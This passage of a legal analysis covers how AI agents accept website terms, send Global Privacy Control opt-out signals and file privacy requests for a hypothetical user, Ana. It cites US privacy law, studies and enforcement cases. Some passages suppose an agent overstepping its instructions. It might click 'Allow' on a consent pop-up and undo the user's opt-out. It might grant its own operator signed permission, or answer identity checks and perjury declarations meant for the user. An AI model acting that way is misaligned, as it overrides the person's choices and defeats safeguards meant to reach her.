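When a customer denies having agreed, the business usually has to prove it. In *Meyer*, Uber did so with a statement from one of its engineers, who used company records to show when and how Meyer had registered and attached pictures of the screens he would have seen. The court decided the question without a trial. Such pictures are weaker evidence when an agent worked from the page's code, and they cannot show what the user had told the agent to do.

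Patel advises companies to decide in advance which event counts as acceptance and to save a dated copy of the exact terms at that moment. The log should record separately what the user instructed, what the system inferred, what the seller presented and what the agent accepted. If the log merges these, a court would have to guess whether Ana or her agent chose an annual plan.

In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, Melcher, Culp and Harned of the law firm Fenwick suggest that developers have an agent pause and show its user the terms before accepting them or, at the least, record what it accepted and show the user afterwards. They also suggest that agents identify themselves as automated, so that the website can pass its terms on to the person. They reason that if the user is not bound, websites may block the agent or bring claims against its developer for unauthorized access.

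If the agent stopped at every set of terms, users would get tired of it and soon approve them in four seconds, as people already do. Showing the terms afterwards is less intrusive but can't undo an acceptance. It would still help Ana if the message listed the few terms she might want to act on and their deadlines, instead of just linking to 40 pages, because she could then refuse arbitration in time.

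*Anumati* proposes a more detailed record for dealings between agents. The accepting agent would have to list every clause and record whether it understood and whether it disputed each one. It could dispute one clause and accept the rest, and the other side would then withhold only the services to which the disputed clause applies. Each later action would add an entry citing the clause the agent had considered. Such a record would be much better evidence than a click alone, but it could hurt the user. If an entry showed that Ana's agent had understood the arbitration clause, the service could use it to argue that she had actual knowledge of the clause.

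### Ana's "Sign up" button

The page links to the terms beside Ana's button, but under the Ninth Circuit's rules it must also explain that signing up means agreeing to them. The words "By signing up, you agree to our Terms of Service" would be enough, since they match the button's label. The Ninth Circuit cited with approval a California decision that accepted this wording beside a "Sign up with email" button. The same words next to a "Start watching" button would be risky.

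The service also has to show that the notice was conspicuous. Courts expect people who start a free trial to be less alert to legal terms, which helps Ana, but opening an account and entering card details suggest a continuing relationship, which helps the service. If the line is legible and close to the button, and has an obvious link, the notice would probably be conspicuous enough for a person.

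Assuming that the click counts as Ana's and was within her instruction, the likely results in the Ninth Circuit are these:

| How the service presented its terms | Agent told Ana nothing | Agent showed Ana the terms and she approved |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notice that matches the button | Probably bound | Bound |
| Faint notice, or wording that does not match | Probably not bound, unless the court imputes the agent's knowledge to her | Probably bound, because she knew of the terms herself |
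| No page, only a direct connection between computers | Depends on whether the service sent its terms | Bound |

Requiring the agent to tick a box reading "I agree to the Terms" would strengthen the service's position in the first column, because courts treat clickwrap as the clearest form of assent, but it would not inform Ana.

The service will probably send her a welcome email with a link to the terms. After *Godun*, that email would not turn a defective sign-up into a contract. But if she opens it, reads about the arbitration clause and keeps watching, the service can argue that, much like Verio, she accepted the terms by continuing.

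## Does an automatic opt-out signal express the user's choice?

Ana never told her agent whether the streaming service may sell her data. If she lives in California, the service may sell it unless she opts out. Her agent could opt out for her by sending the Global Privacy Control (GPC), a signal that some browsers already send to every site they visit. California and at least eleven other states require businesses to treat such a signal as a valid opt-out, even if the user clicked nothing on the site.

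Those laws assume that a person decided to send the signal. The assumption is safe if Ana switched it on herself, but much less safe if a browser maker or the company operating her agent switched it on for her.

### How the signal works

The signal has very little content. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, describe its technical parts:

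- **The header.** When a browser asks for a web page, it sends some lines of technical information with the request. GPC adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1`.
- **The JavaScript property.** Programs running on the page can read the same choice from `navigator.globalPrivacyControl`, and can check it before they load an advertising tracker.
- **The gpc.json file.** A website may publish this small file at a standard address to announce that it honours the signal.

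The header cannot carry a name, a reason or a list of exceptions, and it does not show whether a person or a manufacturer turned it on.

Sebastian Zimmeck, a computer scientist who co-founded Global Privacy Control (GPC), compares it to a little robot that presses the opt-out button on each site. He made the comparison to California's privacy regulator in August 2026, in a session whose slides appear as *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026). Another speaker, Christo Wilson, explained that GPC works better than a button because it arrives with the first request to a site. The software that records a visitor's privacy choices often loads after the trackers, when data may already have left.

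The signal covers only the sale of personal data, its sharing with other companies, and advertising based on what someone does across different sites. It does not exercise the separate CCPA right to limit the use of sensitive data, and the user still sees advertisements. Of the seven legal acts in Ana's errand, GPC could handle one, the objection to the sale of her data.

### What a California business must do

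The regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, goes by the name CalPrivacy. CalPrivacy's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026) sets out what a business that sells or shares data must do when it receives the signal:

1. It must stop selling and sharing any data linked to that browser or device, and to any profile associated with it, even one that identifies the visitor only as something like "user1234".
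2. If it knows who the visitor is, for instance because she has logged in, it must apply the opt-out to everything associated with her account.
3. It must act as soon as feasibly possible and within 15 business days at most. If it sells her data in the meantime, it must notify the buyers and pass on her opt-out.
4. It must show whether it has processed the signal, for example with a message on the site.

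The business may not demand extra information before honoring the signal. If Ana's account settings allow the sale, the signal overrides them, though the business may point out the conflict and ask for her consent. According to the law firm WSGR, CalPrivacy's position is that a business cannot ignore the signal, sell the data and then try to retrieve it within the 15-day deadline.

The effect of an opt-out signal sent by an AI agent depends on which browser the agent uses. If it works inside Ana's own browser and she has turned GPC on, its requests carry the signal. If it uses a browser on servers run by the agent's operator, a signal from that browser covers the browser and the profiles linked to it, which may have no connection with Ana's laptop. But once the agent logs in to her account, the service knows whose data is involved and must apply the opt-out to the whole account.

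An agent that starts each task with a fresh browser must send the signal every time. In an example from the regulations, a consumer clears her cookies and returns to a site that no longer recognises her, and the business has to process her opt-out again.

### Why Do Not Track failed

GPC's predecessor, Do Not Track, was also a browser header. It depended on self-regulation, so websites could ignore the request. California law required them only to disclose how they responded. Kochar and colleagues blame the same lack of enforcement for the failure of an earlier system, P3P, which let websites describe their data practices in a form that browsers could read.

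In 2012 Microsoft turned Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer 10. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, announced that its members did not have to honour signals set by a browser maker, since these did not reflect users' choices. Advertisers had other reasons to resist Do Not Track, but the default gave them one that was easier to defend.

### The states that require recognition

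In August 2026 CalPrivacy listed twelve states that require businesses to honour Global Privacy Control (GPC) or similar signals. Four are in the West (California, Oregon, Colorado and Montana), three are in the middle of the country (Texas, Nebraska and Minnesota), and five are on the East Coast (New Jersey, New Hampshire, Connecticut, Maryland and Delaware). Louisiana will join them in January 2027 and Vermont in January 2028.

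States differ in how they decide which signals count. Colorado publishes a list of recognised mechanisms, which includes GPC. California requires businesses to recognise any signal in a format that is commonly used and recognised by businesses, provided the tool that sends it makes clear to the consumer that it opts her out of sale and sharing. An operating company that invented its own opt-out message for its agents would therefore have little chance of binding anyone. An agent that sends GPC at least uses an accepted format.

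### California's Opt Me Out Act

Until now, users have had to find a browser or add-on that supports the signal. From January 1, 2027, the California Legislature's *AB 566*, known as the Opt Me Out Act, requires any business that develops or maintains a browser to include an easy-to-find setting that lets consumers send an opt-out signal. According to Mahoney's *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026), written for CalPrivacy, it is the first US law of this kind. Browser makers are not liable if a website ignores the signal. The law firm Foley notes that the Act applies to browser makers that are subject to the CCPA and does not cover mobile operating systems.

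The Act requires browsers to offer a setting that consumers can turn on, but not to send the signal by default. The large browser makers do not seem inclined to do so voluntarily. Heer (2026), in *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*, found the option in a test version of Apple's browser in November, but users have to turn it on under the "Advanced" settings. Google's equivalent in Chrome will probably appear only where the law requires it, according to Cubbins (2026), in *Chrome’s GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*.

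### Whether an AI agent is a "browser"

The Act defines a browser as interactive software that consumers use to "locate, access, and navigate internet websites". Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant, plainly fits. Muse is harder to classify because its user types in a goal and the agent then opens a browser by itself.

Muse's users arguably do use it to locate and access websites, even if they never see the pages. The bill's history gives this some support. In April 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a version that covered only software "primarily used" to access websites. The enacted definition has no such limit, so a product can apparently be a browser even if browsing is a small part of what it does.

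However, "interactive" and "navigate" suggest a person who moves from page to page. A later California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis also listed a definition of "browser engine" that included the component that displays web content in a "web-enabled application". That definition would have described many AI agents well, but it is not in the enacted text. Neither committee document explains the change, so the omission is weak evidence of what legislators wanted.

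The Act probably covers an agent that shows its user the pages and lets her take over, and probably does not cover one that reads pages in the background and returns an answer. The background agent may well use an ordinary browser with the required setting, but that browser runs on the servers of the company that operates the agent. Only the company can turn the setting on, unless it gives the user a matching option in the agent.

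### The dispute over default settings

The CCPA calls for regulations that keep opt-out signals "free of defaults constraining or presupposing" the consumer's intent. CalPrivacy has not yet written any such regulations. The eleven other states on its list have a similar rule in their statutes, which require the consumer's affirmative and freely given choice and bar default settings that presuppose it.

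Colorado's rules prohibit turning the signal on by default in a tool preinstalled on a device, such as the browser on a new laptop. But if a consumer adopts a tool that did not come with the device, and its maker markets it as a way to send opt-outs, her decision to use it counts as her choice to opt out.

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), an association of advertising technology companies, wants California to ban opt-out signals that are on by default. Its April 2026 comments to CalPrivacy focus on the browser Brave, which has sent GPC by default since 2020 (NAI, 2026). Brave argues that people who download it have already shown unambiguously that they do not want anyone to sell their data. NAI replies that choosing a browser is a different decision from opting out with every business a person encounters online. Advertising that ignores a user's interests earns websites less money,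 and NAI thinks informed consumers should weigh that against privacy for themselves.

According to NAI, Brave users who do not want to send the signal on a computer or an Android phone have to find a hidden developer page to turn it off. NAI adds that Brave blocks other companies' advertisements while selling its own, so the default may serve Brave's business as well as its users.

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit organisation that tests products, argued the opposite to the agency on the same day. Schwartz and Brookman (2026), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, argue that someone who picks a product marketed as protecting privacy has already chosen to opt out, and that asking her again would add friction to a tool meant to remove it. They would apply the same reasoning to preinstalled software, contrary to Colorado's rule. If a phone comes with several browsers and its owner opens DuckDuckGo,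 a privacy-focused one, they think that choice should count as much as downloading it would.

Both organisations have a stake in the answer, since NAI's members depend on the data that the signal cuts off and Consumer Reports is a founding member of the GPC project. NAI's strongest argument is that the off switch is hidden, because a setting that people cannot easily change is weak evidence of what they want. Its distinction between choosing a browser and opting out is less convincing when the browser's main attraction is that it blocks tracking.

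The underlying disagreement is about who should set the default. Consumers do not choose a default-on opt-out signal, but they did not choose to have their data sold either. California decided that businesses may sell it until the consumer objects, and banning default-on signals protects that default. NAI can fairly answer that the legislature made that decision, and that a browser maker should not be able to reverse it for millions of people with a setting they never noticed.

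### An agent that sends the signal unasked

If the company operating Ana's agent decides that the agent should send GPC to every site, NAI's argument applies more strongly than it does to Brave's default. Ana chose her agent to start a free trial and run similar errands, which is no evidence of her views on data sales.

Consumer Reports' argument doesn't help much either, because it concerns products marketed for privacy. It would cover an agent sold as a privacy assistant, but not a general-purpose one such as Muse. The two sides therefore disagree less about AI agents than about browsers. Neither side gives the company a good reason to treat a user's silence as her choice.

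That does not settle whether the streaming service may ignore the signal. California's current regulation does not make validity depend on how the tool came to send it. It asks about the format and about disclosure, and a public statement about the signal's effect is enough disclosure. The likely results are these:

| Why the agent sends GPC | California's current regulation | States that require an affirmative choice |
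|---|---|---|
| Ana turned it on in the agent's settings | Valid | Requirement met |
| Ana told the agent never to let companies sell her data | Valid, if the company discloses what the signal does | Probably met |
| Ana chose an agent marketed for sending opt-outs, with GPC on by default | Valid, on the same condition | Met in Colorado if the agent did not come with the device; open to dispute elsewhere |
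| A general-purpose agent sends it by default, and the company says so publicly | Probably valid | Probably not met |
| A general-purpose agent sends it by default, and the company tells nobody | Not valid | Not met |

A business cannot easily tell these five cases apart because the header is identical in all of them. It is also not allowed to make the consumer supply more information before it acts. The practical course is to honour every signal, and a mistake does the consumer little harm. CalPrivacy reasoned similarly when it decided that businesses need not verify who is behind an opt-out, because an unverified one could do only minimal harm.

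So a signal Ana didn't ask for may well bind the business without expressing her choice. A defender of the authorization view would want a little input from her. One question when she sets up the agent, such as whether it should tell sites not to sell her data, would move her from the fourth row to the first.

The CCPA also lets a consumer authorize another *person* to opt out for her, including through a signal that indicates her intent. The operating company is legally a person and could take on that role, but only if Ana authorizes it. For other privacy requests, a business may ask for her signed permission, but a GPC signal cannot include one.

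### When the operating company has its own interests

Some companies that operate agents also sell advertising, as Meta does. Such a company could have its agent send GPC to every business except itself and its partners. NAI wants manufacturers to treat their own advertising much as they treat other companies'. It cites Apple, which the French competition authority fined €150 million in 2025 over how its tracking permission prompts burdened other companies. Schwartz and Brookman would also prohibit companies from favoring themselves this way, but they would let users choose which businesses receive the signal, for example only data brokers.

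Schwartz and Brookman report that many businesses now respond to GPC with a pop-up asking visitors to allow the sale of their data after all. A person may be irritated and refuse, but an agent trying to finish a task may click "Allow" to clear the screen, undoing an opt-out that its user chose. The click should not count, because the CCPA's list of people who can give consent does not include software. The business would still record it as consent.

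### Whether businesses obey the signal

Kochar and colleagues conclude that compliance with the signal is improving slowly, based partly on *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). But large gaps remain. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) reports a March 2026 audit of 7,634 websites in which Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases.

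Zimmeck told CalPrivacy about a study by Rasaii and colleagues (2025) of cookies that persist from one site to the next and reach trackers before the visitor has answered a cookie banner. Turning on GPC reduced the number of these cookies by 30% on average, but a user who relies on GPC alone will still be tracked on many sites.

Regulators have brought a series of cases in California, all of which ended in payments:

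| Business | Date | Amount | What happened with opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora, cosmetics shop | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Failed to treat GPC as an opt-out |
| Healthline, health website | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Failed to honour GPC |
| Tractor Supply, farm and garden shop | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Failed to recognise GPC |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Linked a user's devices for advertising but not for opt-outs |
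| PlayOn Sports, youth sports media | March 2026 | $1.1 million | Failed to recognise GPC and relied on links to other organisations' opt-out tools |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 | Ignored browser signals |

The state's attorney general brought the Sephora, Healthline and Disney cases, and CalPrivacy brought the rest. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, reports that CalPrivacy saw the company's "Decline All" button trigger a Meta tracker. The same investigation led to Minnesota's first enforcement action under its consumer privacy law. In September 2025, CalPrivacy began a joint sweep with the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut against businesses that appeared to ignore GPC.

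The Disney case matters most for people who use agents. If Disney links Ana's television, phone and laptop to advertise to her, it must also link them when she opts out. By the same reasoning, a business that links her agent's browser to her other devices for advertising should apply the agent's opt-out signal to all of them.

These cases concern businesses that failed to act on the signal. None appears to have tested the defence that a signal sent by a manufacturer's default is not the consumer's choice. Brave was already sending GPC by default when California settled with Sephora, and the state has treated the signal as valid throughout.

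### What AI products offer

The October 2026 study by Kochar and colleagues is the most direct evidence on AI products. Its seven researchers include Zimmeck and Frischmann, the law professor who wants proof that people understood what they agreed to, so they have a clear position on the subject. They listed the privacy controls that users of AI agents should have, based on existing law and earlier studies of opt-out tools, and then audited what companies offer.

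The researchers began with 22 companies: the ten largest technology firms, the ten most valuable AI firms and the makers of two other popular chatbots. Four had no suitable product for the public, which left 30 products from 18 companies, including ChatGPT, Dots, Claude, Gemini and the Meta AI assistant, but not Muse. An AI model collected the companies' privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation, a second agent rechecked them, and the researchers then reviewed every page.

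Of the 29 products to which the question applied, 14 documented a way to opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising. Eighteen let users refuse to have their data used for training AI models, and seven let users opt out of analytics or product improvement. Companies documented the default state of only 40% of the settings and actions the researchers found, so users often cannot tell how a control is set before they use it.

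The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the advertising result runs from about 31% to 66%. The audit covers what companies document, not whether the controls work, and the researchers looked only from within the United States. Most importantly, the figure describes what the AI company does with its own users' data. It does not show how many agents send an opt-out to the websites they visit, the step that would stop the streaming service from selling Ana's data.

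### Passing the signal along a chain of agents

On the web, a single program, the browser, can send the signal with every request. An AI agent may hand a task to other agents, which call further services, and the user usually knows only the first agent. Ana's agent might ask a specialised agent to compare streaming services, and that agent might send her viewing preferences to several companies. If Ana's agent doesn't pass on her opt-out, none of those companies will receive it.

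Agents communicate through shared technical standards, most commonly the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. Sixteen of the 22 companies use MCP in their own products, and five use Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents with one another. Kochar and colleagues found no field for privacy preferences in the existing protocols. The Universal Commerce Protocol's consent extension does record whether a buyer permits the sale of data, but it covers shopping. An agent that only searches or books through MCP and A2A has no equivalent.

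The researchers therefore put GPC in a general-purpose "meta" field that both protocols already have, and built eight working prototypes. In one, a user with privacy preferences switched on asks for help planning a trip to Japan:

1. The user's main agent sends the request to a search agent, with the signal attached.
2. The search agent calls a web search tool and passes the signal on to it.
3. Another agent writes the itinerary, and it too receives the signal.
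4. The server behind the tools checks the signal before it touches the user's profile. It refuses to save the trip or to read her past activity.

The user gets the same itinerary with or without the preference, but without it the system saves the trip and logs the conversation. In a second prototype, a patient asks about a blood pressure reading. The preferences keep the conversation out of an analytics log, a training dataset and a drug advertising platform without changing the answer.

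In a third prototype, an agent asks eight technology publishers about a phone. The publishers that honour the signal stop logging the request, but the AI provider's log of whom the agent contacted and what it asked hardly changes. So the signal can restrain the outside companies while the AI provider keeps the fullest record.

The prototypes show that passing a preference along a chain is technically easy, but not that real companies would obey it, since the researchers programmed both the sending and receiving systems. Kochar and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent runs on a company's servers, the user has to trust that the company deleted the data.

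The law is also unsettled. California requires an opt-out signal to be in a format that businesses commonly use, so a company that finds a Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal in the "meta" field of an agent's message could argue that it doesn't qualify. That argument would be harder to make about the ordinary web header, which an agent can already send whenever it visits a website.

NAI's comments suggest a sensible test for messages between agents. NAI accepts that a consumer's real choice stays valid when an intermediary relays it, but not that an intermediary can create the choice by filling in the field itself. If Ana set the preference, every agent in the chain can pass it on. If the specialised agent added it on its own initiative, the signal is no more her choice than one her own agent sends unasked. Kochar and colleagues go further and would not let an agent express preferences for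 its user. Under their proposal, users would not need an agent to opt out for them, because no company could use data beyond the user's task unless she had agreed.

### California's rulemaking

CalPrivacy could settle some of these questions. It received 43 written comments before drafting new rules on opt-out signals. Kim and Grenda's *Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS) Rulemaking Recommendations* lists the comments' themes for the agency's board, including "AI handling of GPC" and concerns about presuming what a consumer intends.

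Box Commons' *Preliminary Comment on CPPA Opt-Out Preference Signals* asks what standard should apply when an AI system receives an opt-out signal and must act on it. Online shops may increasingly use such systems, so Ana's agent could send its signal to another AI model that misreads or ignores it. The shop would still be responsible under the existing rules, because they require the business to process the signal and make no exception for the software it uses.

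The agency's staff recommended four changes, none of which concerned AI or defaults, and the board voted 4–0 in August 2026 to proceed with them. On December 4 CalPrivacy (2026) opened the formal process. The proposal would:

- name GPC in the regulations as a valid opt-out signal;
- clarify how signals apply to pseudonymous profiles and to *cookie syncing*, in which companies match the identifiers they each hold for the same person;
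- require businesses to honour the signal before they load any tracker that sells or shares data;
- expand reporting on opt-outs.

Businesses would have to report how many opt-outs arrived by signal, according to WSGR's account of the plans in August. Those figures would not distinguish signals that people chose to send from signals that a browser or agent sent by default.

CalPrivacy's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a draft from October, keeps the two existing conditions for a valid signal: a common format and a clear disclosure of its effect. Under this draft, a company operating an AI agent would still have good reason to expect California businesses to honour a default-on signal, if the company tells the public what the signal does.

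Anyone who wants the agency to address defaults or AI agents can comment until January 20, 2027, the day of its public hearing. By then the Opt Me Out Act will have been in force for almost three weeks, and browser makers will have had to decide how to set the signal without a rule on defaults.

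## Who may file a privacy request for someone else, and what proof may be asked?

Ana can use the Global Privacy Control to tell the streaming service to stop selling her data. To get a copy of the data it holds about her, correct a mistake in it or have it deleted, she or someone acting for her has to file a request. Several states let consumers appoint someone to handle at least some privacy requests for them. How much proof a business may demand depends on the type of request and who sends it.

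### Who can be an authorized agent

CalPrivacy's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define an authorized agent as "a natural person or a business entity" that the consumer has authorized to act for her. Ana's sister could be one, and so could a company that files privacy requests. Her AI agent can't, because it is not a person or a business entity, but the company that operates it can if Ana gives the company signed permission.

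The regulations allow an electronic signature that meets California's version of UETA, so ticking a box beside a clear statement could be enough. But Ana's AI agent could also tick that box, and would then be granting permission to the company that operates it. Under agency law, nobody gains authority just by claiming to have it. An operating company that wants reliable permission should get it from Ana on a screen her agent cannot operate, for instance with a fingerprint.

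An authorized agent must also keep the consumer's information reasonably secure and may use it only to fulfil her requests, verify her identity or prevent fraud. Read literally, the limit on use covers any information that the company acting as her agent collects about her. A company that sells advertising, or whose AI agent also does her shopping, could hardly comply. Such a company therefore has a good reason to avoid the role and to describe its AI agent as a tool that Ana uses.

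### What a business may ask for

California's regulations set different limits for different requests:

| Request | Ana files it herself | An authorized agent files it |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out of sale, sent by signal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Opt-out of sale, or limit on the use of sensitive data, sent by form | Only the details needed to carry it out, with no identity check | Her signed permission |
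| List of the categories of data held | Proof of identity to a "reasonable degree of certainty" | Her signed permission, and one direct check with her |
| Copy of the data itself | Proof to a "reasonably high degree of certainty" | The same |
| Deletion or correction | Either standard, depending on how sensitive the data is and what a mistake could do | The same |

A business can reach a reasonable degree of certainty about Ana's identity by matching two details she provides against reliable details it already holds. For the higher standard, it can match three and ask her to sign a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that she is the person the data describes. If she has a password-protected account, the business can verify her through its usual login, but it must make her prove her identity again before it deletes, corrects or discloses any data.

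For the direct check, the business can ask Ana either to verify her own identity with it or to confirm that she gave the agent permission. It can't make her file the request again herself. Prighter's *Authorized Agents* reproduces an older version of the rule that did not forbid this. The business can't make these checks if she has given the agent a power of attorney under California's Probate Code, but it can't require her to give one.

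### Why an opt-out needs less proof

A false request for a copy of someone's data can do serious harm. A stalker could learn where Ana lives, and a thief could collect enough details to open a credit card in her name. A false deletion request can destroy things she wanted to keep, such as family photographs, an example the regulations give. But if a stranger opts her out of data sales, she loses very little and can reverse the opt-out.

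According to Schwartz and Brookman, CalPrivacy also justified the rule by pointing out that some businesses had used verification to obstruct people who wanted to opt out. Identity checks can also defeat the purpose of a privacy request by leaving the business with more personal data than it started with. A business may ask for the name of someone who is opting out, but not for a picture of her holding her driver's licence.

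A business can refuse an opt-out request if it has a good-faith, reasonable and documented belief that the request is fraudulent, but it must explain the refusal to whoever sent it.

This reasoning does not fully explain why a helper needs signed permission. If a false opt-out does so little harm that nobody has to prove who they are, it is odd to demand paperwork from someone who says she is acting for Ana. An impostor can avoid the requirement by typing Ana's name into the form. The rule therefore burdens honest helpers more than dishonest ones, and it gives developers of AI agents a reason to have them file opt-outs in the user's name.

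### Colorado, Connecticut, Texas and Oregon

Colorado, Connecticut, Texas and Oregon give agents a narrower role. Consumers there may appoint an authorized agent only to opt out, so a business may ignore an agent's request for access, correction or deletion. It must comply with an agent's opt-out request if it can verify, with commercially reasonable effort, both the consumer's identity and the agent's authority. Unlike California's law, these provisions do not ban identity checks for opt-outs.

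These states are more flexible about how a consumer appoints an agent. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025) quotes the state's statute, under which a consumer can appoint an agent through a link, a browser extension, a browser or device setting, or any other technology that allows her to opt out. Colorado, Connecticut and Texas have similar lists, and all three describe the technology as one that indicates the consumer's intent to opt out.

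In all four states the authorized agent must be another person, so the browser is only a means of appointing one. The wording still suits AI agents quite well. If Ana turns on a setting in her AI agent labelled "Opt me out of data sales", that act could appoint the company that runs the agent, without a separate form. A setting that was already on when she installed the software would be a weak basis for an appointment, because the statutes require the consumer to designate the agent and Ana would not have chosen anyone.

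Texas lets businesses refuse for some additional reasons. For example, a business need not comply if it cannot verify with reasonable effort that the consumer lives in Texas, or if it does not process similar requests under other states' laws. An operating company that files the same opt-out for users in all five states would therefore have to attach more information in some states than in others.

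### When Ana's AI agent fills in the form

Suppose Ana tells her agent to stop a streaming service from selling her data. The agent opens the service's opt-out form in her browser, enters her name and email address, and submits it. To the service, the request appears to come from Ana. If it counts as her own request, the service isn't allowed to check her identity or ask for signed permission. If it counts as a request from the company that operates the agent, acting as her authorized agent, the service may refuse it until it receives her signed permission.

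California's regulations do not mention this case. They define an authorized agent in a way that excludes software, and nothing in the rules on opt-outs requires the consumer to do her own typing. If Ana dictated the form to a friend at the keyboard, most people would call the request hers. The most sensible test seems to be who decided to make the request, which leads to different results depending on what she told the software:

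| What Ana did | Whose request is it? | What may the service ask for before it honours an opt-out? |
|---|---|---|
| Told her agent to opt her out at this service | Hers, made with a tool | Only details needed to carry it out |
| Told her agent never to let companies sell her data | Probably hers, since the instruction covers this case | The same |
| Joined a scheme in which the operating company chooses businesses and writes to them in its own name | The company's, as authorized agent | Her signed permission |
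| Said nothing about data sales | Nobody with authority made one | In practice the same as in the first row, because the service cannot tell the difference |

The last row describes Ana's free trial. Her agent's opt-out would probably work, but only because the service has no right to investigate it. If the company later asked her and she approved the opt-out, that would remove most of the doubt about the agent's authority.

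Businesses can object that this test is hard to apply, because it depends on who decided and they can't see Ana's instructions. This matters little for opt-outs, since a mistaken opt-out costs the business only the income from selling data she may not have wanted it to sell.

Requests for data are more difficult. If Ana has no account, the service may ask for the declaration under penalty of perjury. Her agent could fill in her name and click, but the declaration has value only because a person who lies in it risks prosecution. Software doesn't face that risk, and Ana would be swearing to a document she had never seen. The agent should stop and give her the declaration to sign, even if she asked for the data.

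The agent's access to the consumer's email weakens other checks too. Many businesses verify a consumer by emailing her a link. If the agent can read her inbox, it can click the link itself, so the click proves only that someone or something can open her mail. The regulations also let a business ask the consumer to confirm her permission directly. This is the one step designed to reach her, so presumably she is supposed to answer, not the agent.

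The same inbox may also receive the reply. A full copy of Ana's data could include years of viewing habits, her addresses and her payment records, and the operating company might hold all of it. If the company is her authorized agent, the regulations forbid it from using that information for anything other than handling her request. If it merely supplied a tool and the request is treated as Ana's own, the request is easier to file, but that rule does not apply, and she depends on the company's privacy policy and general privacy law to protect her data.

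### What happens when people use helpers

In 2020 Consumer Reports asked 543 Californians to opt out of the sale of their data by 214 data brokers, companies that sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. On more than four in ten of the brokers' sites, at least one of three testers couldn't find the opt-out link. These volunteers made their own requests, and their difficulty is a large part of the case for letting people have someone else file for them.

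A year later the organisation acted as the helper itself. Consumer Reports' *On Authorized Agents* describes 204 requests for personal data that it sent to 21 companies for 104 consumers, 15 of whom had given it a power of attorney. Each company handled the requests differently:

- An information broker gave the consumer 30 minutes to verify her identity after the agent filed the request.
- A telecommunications company allowed 24 hours for her to verify her phone number and email address and upload an identity document.
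- At least two companies asked consumers for verification despite the power of attorney. One was a genealogy company that wanted copies of identity cards. It seemed to back down after Consumer Reports reminded it of the rule.
- Some companies sent the data to the consumer and some to the agent. An identity management business would send it only to the agent.

If the consumer missed the deadline, the company usually denied the whole request. Short deadlines are especially awkward when someone else files the request, because the consumer doesn't know when the email will come. Consumer Reports gives the example of a nurse on shift, who can't keep watching her inbox for weeks. An AI agent could easily meet a 30-minute deadline, but it would have to answer a question meant for the consumer.

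Consumer Reports asked regulators to give people five business days to verify their identity and to let them choose who receives the data. It also proposed that agents verify a person's identity once, with the kind of technology that lets people sign in to one site with an account from another, and then give each business only the details it needs. The study is small and involved only one agent, which was well known and unusually careful, so it may understate the trouble a less familiar company would have.

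Consumer Reports' app Permission Slip acts as an authorized agent under the CCPA and has helped people file more than 2 million requests. Schwartz and Brookman report that some businesses still write only to the consumer after the agent has proved its authority. Others update the agent without identifying the consumer. The agent may then conclude that a business is ignoring the law when it has already replied to the consumer. Schwartz and Brookman want CalPrivacy to require businesses to copy the agent on their replies to consumers.

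Consumer Reports also describes an audit of 120 businesses that must comply with the CCPA. It reports that 36 of them (30%) made people verify themselves before opting out, which the regulations forbid. One, a national grocery chain, required everyone to confirm an email address before making any privacy request. Consumer Reports runs an agent service, so it has a stake in these rules, but the ban on requiring verification for opt-outs is clear.

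### Fines for asking too much

CalPrivacy has penalized several companies for demanding too much proof from people opting out. In March 2025 Honda agreed to pay $632,500. It had demanded a name, address, telephone number and other details from people who only wanted to opt out, and had made consumers confirm directly that they had authorized an agent to opt out for them. The regulations allow that confirmation only for requests to access, correct or delete data. The clothing retailer Todd Snyder paid $345,178 that May, partly because it had required people to verify their identity before opting out.

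Ford's fine also concerned opt-out verification. According to De La Torre, the Polaris settlement covered email verification too. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports that in August 2026 the agency settled with an Iowa data broker that had allegedly required unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out.

These cases help anyone who opts out through an AI agent. If a business cannot ask Ana for identification, it cannot reject her agent's request because an identity check failed. Whether it can refuse to deal with an AI agent at all is a separate question, and none of the companies appears to have argued that the person opting out was a machine.

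### The businesses' complaints

Businesses also have complaints about these requests, some of them well founded. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises companies, expected requests from authorized agents to rise exponentially in 2026 because mobile apps let people send them to many companies at once. It reports that some agents leave out required documents or write to a general inbox instead of using the company's form. Some consumers give the wrong state of residence, or live in a state with no privacy law and so have no right to make the request.

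California's rules already let a business refuse an agent's request until it receives signed permission. Fisher Phillips goes too far when it tells companies to confirm both the agent's authority and the consumer's identity before fulfilling *any* request. That advice fits Oregon, where the statute provides for both checks, but a company that followed it for opt-outs in California would be doing what CalPrivacy fined Honda for.

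Schwartz and Brookman found that companies offering an email address for privacy requests often reply by sending people to a web form, even when the email contained everything needed. The Oregon Department of Justice says companies often tell consumers to opt out through their own accounts, which leaves an authorized agent with no way to submit the request, although the law requires one. An agent that writes to a general inbox may therefore have done so because it could not find a proper address.

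The volume of requests is a harder concern to answer. An app has to persuade each person to sign up and choose what to send, whereas an AI agent could file requests with every site it visits with almost no effort. But most of those requests would be opt-outs, which a business can process automatically. For the others, the CCPA lets a business charge a fee or refuse if one consumer's requests are manifestly unfounded or excessive, especially because they are repetitive. A user whose faulty agent files the same request every night could therefore be charged or refused.

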